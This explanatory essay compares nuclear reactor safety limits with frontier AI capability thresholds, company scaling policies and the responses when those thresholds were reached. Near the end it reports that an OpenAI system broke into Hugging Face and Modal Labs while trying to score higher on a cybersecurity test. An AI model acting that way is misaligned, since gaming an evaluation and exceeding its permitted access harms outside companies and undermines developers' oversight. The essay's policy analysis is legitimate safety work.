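LOFT first ran a loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear-heated core on December 9, 1978, five years after the rule. In that test and another in May 1979, researchers reproduced a complete break in one of a large reactor's four inlet pipes, with part of the emergency cooling not working.

The cladding peaked at about 960°F in the December test and 1,185°F in the May test, which used more power. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) explains why the fuel stayed so cool. A few seconds after the break, hot fluid from the core reached the broken pipe and began to boil, which sharply reduced the mass flowing out. The main pumps were still pushing water in through the intact pipes, so for about two seconds more water entered the vessel than left it. The surplus flowed up through the core and wetted the rods again.

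The predictions had missed the rewetting. After the December test, the researchers adjusted their model until it reproduced the rewetting, then used it to recalculate the May test. The adjusted model still did not reproduce the rewetting in the May test, although its estimate of the peak temperature was closer.

Six organizations had submitted predictions for the May test. *Supplement to Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) lists when each expected the cladding to be hottest.

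| Source of the figure | Type of calculation | Seconds after the break |
|---|---|---|
| LOFT measurement | None | 4.95 |
| LOFT program | Realistic | 4.5 |
| Los Alamos, with a different equation for rewetting | Realistic | 5.0 |
| Combustion Engineering | Realistic | 6 |
| Electric Power Research Institute's contractor | Realistic | 15.5 |
| NRC | Licensing | 36 |
| Los Alamos, standard version | Realistic | 40 |
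| Exxon Nuclear | Licensing | 45.9 |

At Los Alamos, changing one equation moved the predicted peak from 40 seconds to 5. A model this sensitive would have been a poor basis for a limit if its users had treated its output as true. The licensing calculations also got the course of the accident wrong, but they erred on the safe side by predicting that the rods would stay hot for longer than they did.

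Leach and Linebarger calculated that a full-size commercial reactor would probably rewet in the same way, and concluded that the licensing rules were more conservative than anyone had realized. This was somewhat optimistic, because the rewetting depended on the pumps. In a later LOFT test, with the pumps switched off and the emergency water delayed, the cladding reached about 1,480°F. Researchers also suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the rods had helped to cool them. Even so, the temperature in the later test was about 720°F below the limit.

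In 1988, the NRC amended 10 CFR 50.46 to allow realistic models. An owner that uses one must estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. In its guidance, the agency accepts 95%. The limits did not change, and owners may still use the assumptions of 1973. LOFT and other experiments had shown that those assumptions restricted plants more than necessary, and had given engineers the record of past errors they needed to estimate a realistic model's uncertainty.

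### Why pessimism worked, and where it did not

The AEC could assume a worst case because physical limits defined one. Coolant can leave a broken pipe only so fast, decay heat falls along a known curve, and the core contains a fixed amount of zirconium. Researchers could also build a smaller reactor, break it on purpose and measure the result. An AI developer can assume that a misuse filter fails completely, but to set a limit that way, the developer also needs some bound on the resulting harm.

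The reactor bound depended partly on a choice about which accident to design for. If the reactor vessel burst, water could escape faster than from any broken pipe, and the emergency cooling would be useless. The advisory committee raised this in 1965 and asked for designs that could cope with it. No manufacturer had one, so the AEC relied on better steel, welding and inspection to make a burst very unlikely, and based the cooling requirements on a broken pipe.

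Analysts also have to know which assumption is pessimistic, because one that is pessimistic about the fuel can be optimistic about the reactor vessel. More emergency water helps cool the fuel, but by 1967 the regulatory staff and the committee were worried that cold water hitting a hot vessel could crack its wall.

The biggest gap was in the choice of accident. While researchers prepared to test the largest possible break, Three Mile Island lost coolant through one small valve. LOFT's managers moved the small-break tests forward, and on May 31, 1979, the crew opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer. None of the computer models correctly predicted the long-term pressure, partly because nobody knew how the valve behaved with water passing through it. The pressurizer filled while there was steam elsewhere in the system, and its gauge read higher than the true level. A similar high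 reading had convinced the operators at Three Mile Island that they had plenty of water, and an analysis of the largest break, however pessimistic, would not have warned them.

### Software and AI inside nuclear plants

Software has no equivalent of a break in the largest pipe, which reactor designers used as a worst case. Pumps wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from records of many similar pumps, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. If four protection channels run the same program, all four can fail together.

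Testing can support only a modest claim about reliability. Suppose a program has passed *n* realistic tests, chosen at random, without a failure. To be 95% confident that it fails no more often than a proportion *p* of the time, the tester needs roughly:

*n* = 3 ÷ *p*

The program must therefore pass about 30,000 tests to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and about three million to support a claim of one in a million. British practice has been to accept no claim much better than one in 10,000 for a single system that depends on software, however carefully its developers wrote it.

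If a plant needs more than that, its designers add a backup that works differently. At Sizewell B in England, a computer-based system and a separate hard-wired one can each trip the reactor. To use invented numbers, if one system fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 million demands. But if there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a mistake in a shared specification disables both, the pair fails about a hundred times as often.

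The failure probability of AI is even harder to estimate. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. The paper covers AI that nuclear plants might use, such as an aid for control room operators. The regulators consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. The formula above also requires tests that resemble real use, but an AI system may encounter data unlike anything in its training or change when its developers retrain it.

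The three regulators therefore look to the surrounding system for safety. A conventional device can restrict the AI's outputs to a range that engineers have shown to be safe, so that even an unexpected failure does no harm. If nothing else could prevent severe consequences, they think using AI would be very hard to justify. The benefit may outweigh the risk when the consequences are tolerable, as when a robot spares workers a radiation dose at a glovebox.

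They also warn about indirect effects. An AI system might recommend less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, so does the reactor, and the protection system has to operate more often than its designers intended.

Restricting outputs works well for a valve controller, because engineers can say which valve positions are safe. It is much less useful for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list the safe answers to every question.

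The British regulator published its strategy for AI in April 2024 and later commissioned a study from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do. This makes hazard analysis very difficult, because an analyst looks for departures from intended behavior. Adelard recommends examining the whole system, including its human supervisors, before the AI component. It mostly assumes that the AI does not learn while in use, because otherwise the owner would have to show that every possible change in the AI's behavior was safe. It also expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so AI could affect a plant whose owner never chose to install any.

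### Limits for unfamiliar reactors

New reactor designs have a milder version of this problem. Their physics can be tested, but they have less operating experience, and some lack the fuel rods and high-pressure water that the older limits protect.

For these designs the NRC has an alternative set of rules, 10 CFR Part 53. Its section *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* still requires LCOs, surveillance requirements and administrative controls. But it defines an LCO as the lowest performance at which the plant would still meet stated safety criteria in the accidents its designers have analyzed. The older rule refers only to what "safe operation" requires. Every safety-related component must have an LCO, and other equipment that matters for safety needs its own control measures.

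Tying the limits to an outcome lets the regulator use one standard for very different reactors. It also makes each limit depend more on the accident analysis, which is least tested for new designs.

Part 53 also requires a limit on the inventory of radioactive material that could cause a release above the criteria in one of those accidents. Errors in the analysis affect this limit less than the others, because the reactor cannot release more than it contains, however the accident unfolds.

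## How precise are the thresholds that AI developers and regulators have written?

An American reactor's operating limits are set out in one document that the NRC has approved. The nearest equivalents for frontier AI appear in company policies, statutes and a voluntary European code. Most describe a level of ability in words. The main exception is a numerical threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model.

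### Weapons, cyberattacks and AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (the policy's example is an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

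The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, there might be only hundreds of such specialists, the team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

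OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for help to novices, measured against what they could do with the tools of 2021. It also has thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic's table leaves out. A model reaches the higher one, called Critical, if it can produce zero-day exploits of every severity on its own for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

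OpenAI is replacing this framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applies the Critical cyber threshold.

Both companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models reach Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

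Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress quite carefully. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computation as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, as much as in two normal years. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

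OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for the same danger at five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months. At that speed, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 might take four weeks. A research agent better than any human scientist would also reach the threshold. Neither company derives its factor, two or five, from a calculation of how fast progress can go before people lose control of it.

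Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm. One level for AI research concerns progress that has accelerated substantially beyond historical rates, and another concerns a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

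### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

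The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment. The committee uses its judgment to weigh all the evidence, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

An indicative threshold resembles a reactor's trip setpoint in that both are fixed in advance and should give a warning before something worse happens. But a reactor's control rods drop automatically when it reaches its setpoint, while a high test score at OpenAI starts a discussion. The company can act before that discussion ends. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its controls on a model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

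Google DeepMind also sets scores in advance. They are supposed to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, so they leave some room for growth between measurements.

Anthropic's policy does not specify the tests. The company writes a risk report every three to six months, arguing from whatever evidence it has. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the report if it covers models beyond the AI research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

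Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its part on AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes rests on eight claims, with conclusions such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can follow the argument, but they cannot combine these words the way Westinghouse combines instrument errors.

In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the AI research threshold. The company acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

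### What governments and campaigners have written

The developers' frontier safety frameworks came first, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those who follow its chapter on safety and security must define "systemic risk tiers" for each major risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers must also include a safety margin, and they may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

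This is a good description of what a threshold should contain, but the Code gives no value for any tier or margin. The NRC's template also leaves most numbers for each reactor owner to fill in. However, the owner gets them from a safety analysis using methods the NRC can check, while AI developers have no accepted method for calculating a tier.

Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for training compute. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

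Developers can estimate this figure before training begins. For most language models, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

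Red lines are the least precise. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. Its organizers give examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without authorization, but the Call leaves the lines themselves to governments. It suggests building on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments. Those commitments define thresholds with imprecise words like "significantly" and "many", so any agreement that adopts their thresholds will be imprecise too.

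### The British tests for an operating rule

British inspectors have a checklist for judging whether someone has written a limit well. ONR uses the term "operating rule" for limits and conditions of every kind, and its guide expects a rule to have the following qualities:

- **Derived from the safety case.** The rule follows from the documented argument that the plant is safe.
- **Written as a limit.** "No more than one canister in the glovebox" is a rule. The steps for moving a canister belong in a separate instruction.
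- **Measurable.** Operators understand the quantity and can readily measure it.
- **Unambiguous.** The wording avoids qualifiers such as "approximately".
- **Simple.** The rule does not combine many conditions.
- **Practicable.** There is evidence that people and equipment can respond in the time allowed.
- **Robust.** The margin is large enough that instrument error, drift or a delay between measurements cannot hide a breach.

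The table applies these tests to one threshold of each kind.

| Test | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Anthropic's AI research threshold (doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the safety case | Partly: it follows from a described threat, but no analysis shows how much help is safe | Partly: it follows from a described threat, but no analysis shows how many systems is too many | Partly: the concern is runaway acceleration, but no analysis leads to a factor of two |
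| Written as a limit | Yes: it describes a state, separately from the response | Yes: it describes a state, separately from the response | Yes: it describes a state, separately from the response |
| Measurable | No: testers cannot observe real attackers and must use substitutes | Mostly: an exploit works or it doesn't, but testers cannot attack real critical systems freely | Partly: the pace can be estimated, but AI's share of it is a matter of inference |
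| Unambiguous | No: "significantly" has no value | No: "many" and "hardened" have no values | Partly: "double" is defined, but "plausible" and "substantially" are not |
| Simple | Yes: one kind of user and one kind of help | Partly: two alternatives, each with several qualifiers | No: two baselines, a cause and a forecast |
| Practicable | Mostly: the planned safeguards already exist, but there is no deadline | Partly: the company can halt development, but had not specified the safeguards that would let it resume | Partly: the company lists its plans, but cannot guarantee safety at this level |
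| Robust to measurement error | No: no stated margin | Partly: testers treat results as a lower bound, with no stated margin | Partly: the company can act on a forecast, with no stated range of error |

OpenAI's cyber threshold is strongest on measurement. If a model breaks into 5 of 40 test systems, nobody would dispute the count, but people could easily disagree about whether 5 is "many", or whether the test systems were as well defended as a real power grid.

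The AI research threshold contains the most arithmetic and is still hard to interpret. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a financial filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Whether the threshold has been crossed therefore depends on which of the two is being assessed.

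The result in the first row matters most. A committee could easily make the threshold less ambiguous by replacing "many" with "at least ten", but it would be no safer unless the committee had a reason for choosing ten. ONR's inspectors would be suspicious of a precise number with no analysis behind it.

Capability thresholds more closely resemble what ONR calls "theoretical" limits, which mark the point where a physical change begins, such as the melting of fuel cladding. ONR says that limits operators control directly, such as how many pumps must be available, can be more important. A reactor crew keeps well short of melting the cladding by obeying limits on pressure, temperature and power. In the AI frameworks, the scores that OpenAI and Google DeepMind set in advance come closest to these lower operating limits.

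### Capability as a stand-in for risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes guidance from a safety standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability threshold measures neither. For a model's knowledge of biology to lead to deaths, someone has to want a weapon, get access to the model, get past its safeguards, succeed in the laboratory and release the weapon without being stopped.

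Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks if a developer gives 200 vetted vaccine researchers access to one and publishes the other for anyone to download and modify. The risk can also rise while the model stays the same, such as when someone publishes a reliable way around its filter. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment if the company makes a major change to how it offers a model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the old assessment no longer applies as a result.

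Reactor limits and AI thresholds both rely on indirect measures of danger, such as cladding temperature and an AI model's score on a biology test. Experiments on heated cladding directly supported the 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature, but nobody has measured how the number of attacks changes with the test score.

Training compute is a less direct indicator of harm than capability is. Anyone with the training records can check a compute threshold, and it would pass most of ONR's tests, but it fails the one about derivation because no analysis shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

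The connection between training compute and capability also weakens over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations this year with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year. In a little over two years, they could match it with fewer than 10²⁵, the European threshold. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can make new capabilities possible with less training than before.

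Like the NRC's limit on a new reactor's radioactive inventory, a limit on compute restricts a quantity without requiring anyone to predict an accident, but it doesn't cap the harm a model can do. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models. The European law uses it roughly this way, to establish a presumption that brings further duties and that a developer can contest.

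"Significant help" is much closer to harm, because it refers to what a person could do with the model that they could not do without it. Measuring that requires a comparison with conditions that no longer exist. OpenAI compares novices with users of 2021's tools, and researchers with their own productivity in 2024. The baseline for Anthropic's new weapons threshold is a hypothetical team with access to only the best models of 2023. Testers can deny volunteers AI during an experiment, but the volunteers keep whatever they have already learned from it. The AI research threshold is even harder to assess, because it depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, and Anthropic has no comparable company to measure itself against whose researchers have worked without it.

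A threshold on Google DeepMind's "expected harm" is a threshold on risk, because expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. To apply it strictly, the company would have to estimate every step between a model's answer and a casualty.

### The argument over flexible wording

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, resembled a reactor license more than its present policy does. It required evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer in scale between the models tested and the point at which models might become dangerous. The company dropped or loosened both requirements in October 2024.

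Anthropic's reasons came from a year of trying to follow these rules. One round of evaluations was three days late, and the company found that the short interval led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In one domain, the evaluations had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold with the available techniques. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It still considered a precise buffer a worthwhile goal, but thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support one.

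Anthropic also argued that a fixed list of tests may miss new dangers, or may stop a model that poses little risk. Its first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. By 2024, the company no longer thought that ability, at the level it had originally chosen, justified those safeguards. In 2026 it made a similar argument about safeguards for future models. It had found specific lists of controls too rigid, and now prefers to describe what a developer must be able to argue convincingly.

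This is a strong argument against choosing numbers that nobody can justify. Engineers could justify Beaver Valley's 30 psi allowance because they knew how large each instrument error was likely to be. Anthropic had no comparable record of errors to support its sixfold buffer.

The argument is weaker for schedules. A reactor crew can extend most test intervals by 25%, which is about three weeks for a three-month interval. Under that rule, an evaluation three days late would have counted as on time. Reactor specifications contain many such allowances, all written in advance, so a developer can set a precise deadline and still have some flexibility.

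Competition is another reason for the looser policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and the company announces the change. The NRC does not let an owner raise a pressure limit because another plant is running at higher pressure. Competition may affect what a developer should do at a threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold itself has to be vague.

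The main objection to flexible wording is that it lets the developer decide what its own limit means. In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk and then compares the results of its analysis with them. They find that emerging practices in frontier AI are often out of line with established frameworks like this one, or may undermine them. If a developer can decide what "significantly" means after seeing the test results, the criterion does not constrain it much. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, acknowledging that one organization's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's and that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments.

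This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, as it did with the AI research threshold. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. The July version excludes a case that a reader might have expected it to cover, in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are diminishing. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of self-reinforcing acceleration and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

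Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold even under the narrower wording, so the change did not exempt it from any requirements. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. By contrast, Millstone's owner had to persuade the NRC, an outside regulator, to allow even a change as small as averaging the readings from three thermometers.

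Some critics would start from the level of risk instead. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) proposes specific thresholds for several kinds of risk and advises aiming for "good, not perfect" ones while data are scarce. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers first state how much risk is too much, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds. It still recommends relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because risk is harder to estimate reliably.

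An invented example shows what the conversion involves. Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than one catastrophic attack per 1,000 years. If every attempt has the same chance of success:

allowed increase in the chance of success = allowed added attacks per year ÷ attempts per year

If ten groups a year try to build a weapon with the model's help, the limit on how much it can raise each group's chance of success is 0.001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000. If 100 groups try, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows how many groups would try, so the capability threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten before anyone has tested the model.

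A developer could not directly test whether a model stays within even the larger allowance. By the rule for testing software, that would take about 30,000 realistic attempts without a success, while a laboratory study might have a few hundred volunteers. The developer would instead have to estimate the chance of each step in an attack separately and combine the results, as a PRA does for a reactor.

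## What happens when an AI threshold is reached?

Developers have had to act at their thresholds without such estimates. Twice in 2025, a company strengthened its safeguards because it could not tell whether a new model had reached a threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached one. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it had delayed training its next model.

### Two precautions in 2025

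At the time, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which meant the company trained it to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 had to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on ASL-3 before any of its models needed it, because it expected that one soon might.

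In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that included filters and more than 100 security controls. The filters check conversations in real time for help with weapons. The security controls include a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. This did not establish that the model had reached the weapons threshold, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. But the company's policy required it to apply the stronger standard if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Similarly, reactor crews must eventually treat equipment as failed if its required test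 is overdue.

The protections took effect with the release, so there was no deadline. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could later relax the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Under the policy, Anthropic could release a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards only after putting them in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. If it could not do so at once, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. This default shutdown was much like a reactor's, except that the policy set no deadline for it.

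Two months later, on July 17, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI had warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and had promised not to release one above it without strong safeguards, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. It treated the agent as High and activated the matching safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

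Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that on one test of ten hard biology questions, the agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. If the questions were a random sample of such problems, a score of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Caution was reasonable given such limited evidence.

OpenAI set no deadline in this case either. Its leaders make these decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and they could have reversed this one. But in its next major release, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment, in almost the same words.

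In both cases, the companies acted before anyone had shown that a model had crossed the threshold, which left some margin. Nobody has said how wide that margin is, and it depends on how much the company trusts its own tests, so an overconfident developer would act later than a cautious one with the same results. The precaution was also fairly cheap, since each company could still sell its product with a filter attached. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to act on, because the activity that creates the danger is the company's own work.

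### Reaching the threshold for AI research

This threshold is double the past pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher true figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the unpublished version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

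On November 2, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR published its own assessment three days later. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

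METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

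The main public measurement is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

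The threshold lies inside the measurement's range of error. Engineers would deal with this by placing a trip setpoint lower. METR's upper bound is about 1.47 times its central estimate, so to be confident of acting before the true pace reached 2, Anthropic would have to act at a measured value of:

2 ÷ (2.8 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 1.36

The pace had passed that point before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report drew wide comment.

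Doubling the overall pace of progress also requires a much larger change in how research is done. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the pace means that effective scale grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, an improvement that would normally take three years.

Cotra argues that better methods come from both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments is not growing any faster, researchers must work nine times as fast to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra roughly estimates that they must work about ten times as fast, partly because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

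If this simple model is right, the threshold gives a late warning. Researchers working four times as fast would find improvements twice as fast. With computing power growing as usual, overall progress would be only 1.5 times normal.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a check planned for the assessment midway through, which would have covered how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

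Westinghouse also keeps its instrument errors out of public reports, but the NRC can see the proprietary figures and refuse an application if they are not good enough. METR saw Anthropic's figures but could only describe its conclusions. It noted that companies might deny it access in the future if it criticized redactions. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

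Even so, the outside check made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but it also judged that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. If they had, 118 days passed before Anthropic declared it met. A company that reports on its risks every three to six months can easily be that late, just as a monthly test can leave a broken generator undiscovered for weeks.

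METR (2026) had already criticized the evidence in its review of Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's case inadequate. The case relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the case overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could replace researchers entirely.

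The November declaration triggered the policy's requirement for outside review of redacted risk reports and the company's planned protections for such models, but it did not trigger a pause. Anthropic's own leaders decided that the threshold had been met, and there was no restriction for anyone to lift.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

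In that passage, Amodei does not connect the delay to the threshold Anthropic had declared met on November 10. There was also no incident or credible suspicion of one. The evidence was the company's own view that its protections were not good enough yet. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can extend it. The company needs nobody's permission to start training in January.

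Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can be expensive for one company and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, because its competitors can continue their work. But the main purpose of this delay was to make the model safer and harder to steal.

The decision was also hard to predict from the company's earlier statements. A month before, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

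In July, one of OpenAI's AI systems broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

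One rule in Anthropic's essay is easier to predict. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited. But the wait ends on schedule whatever the company has learned by then, whereas a reactor crew returns a pump to service when it works.

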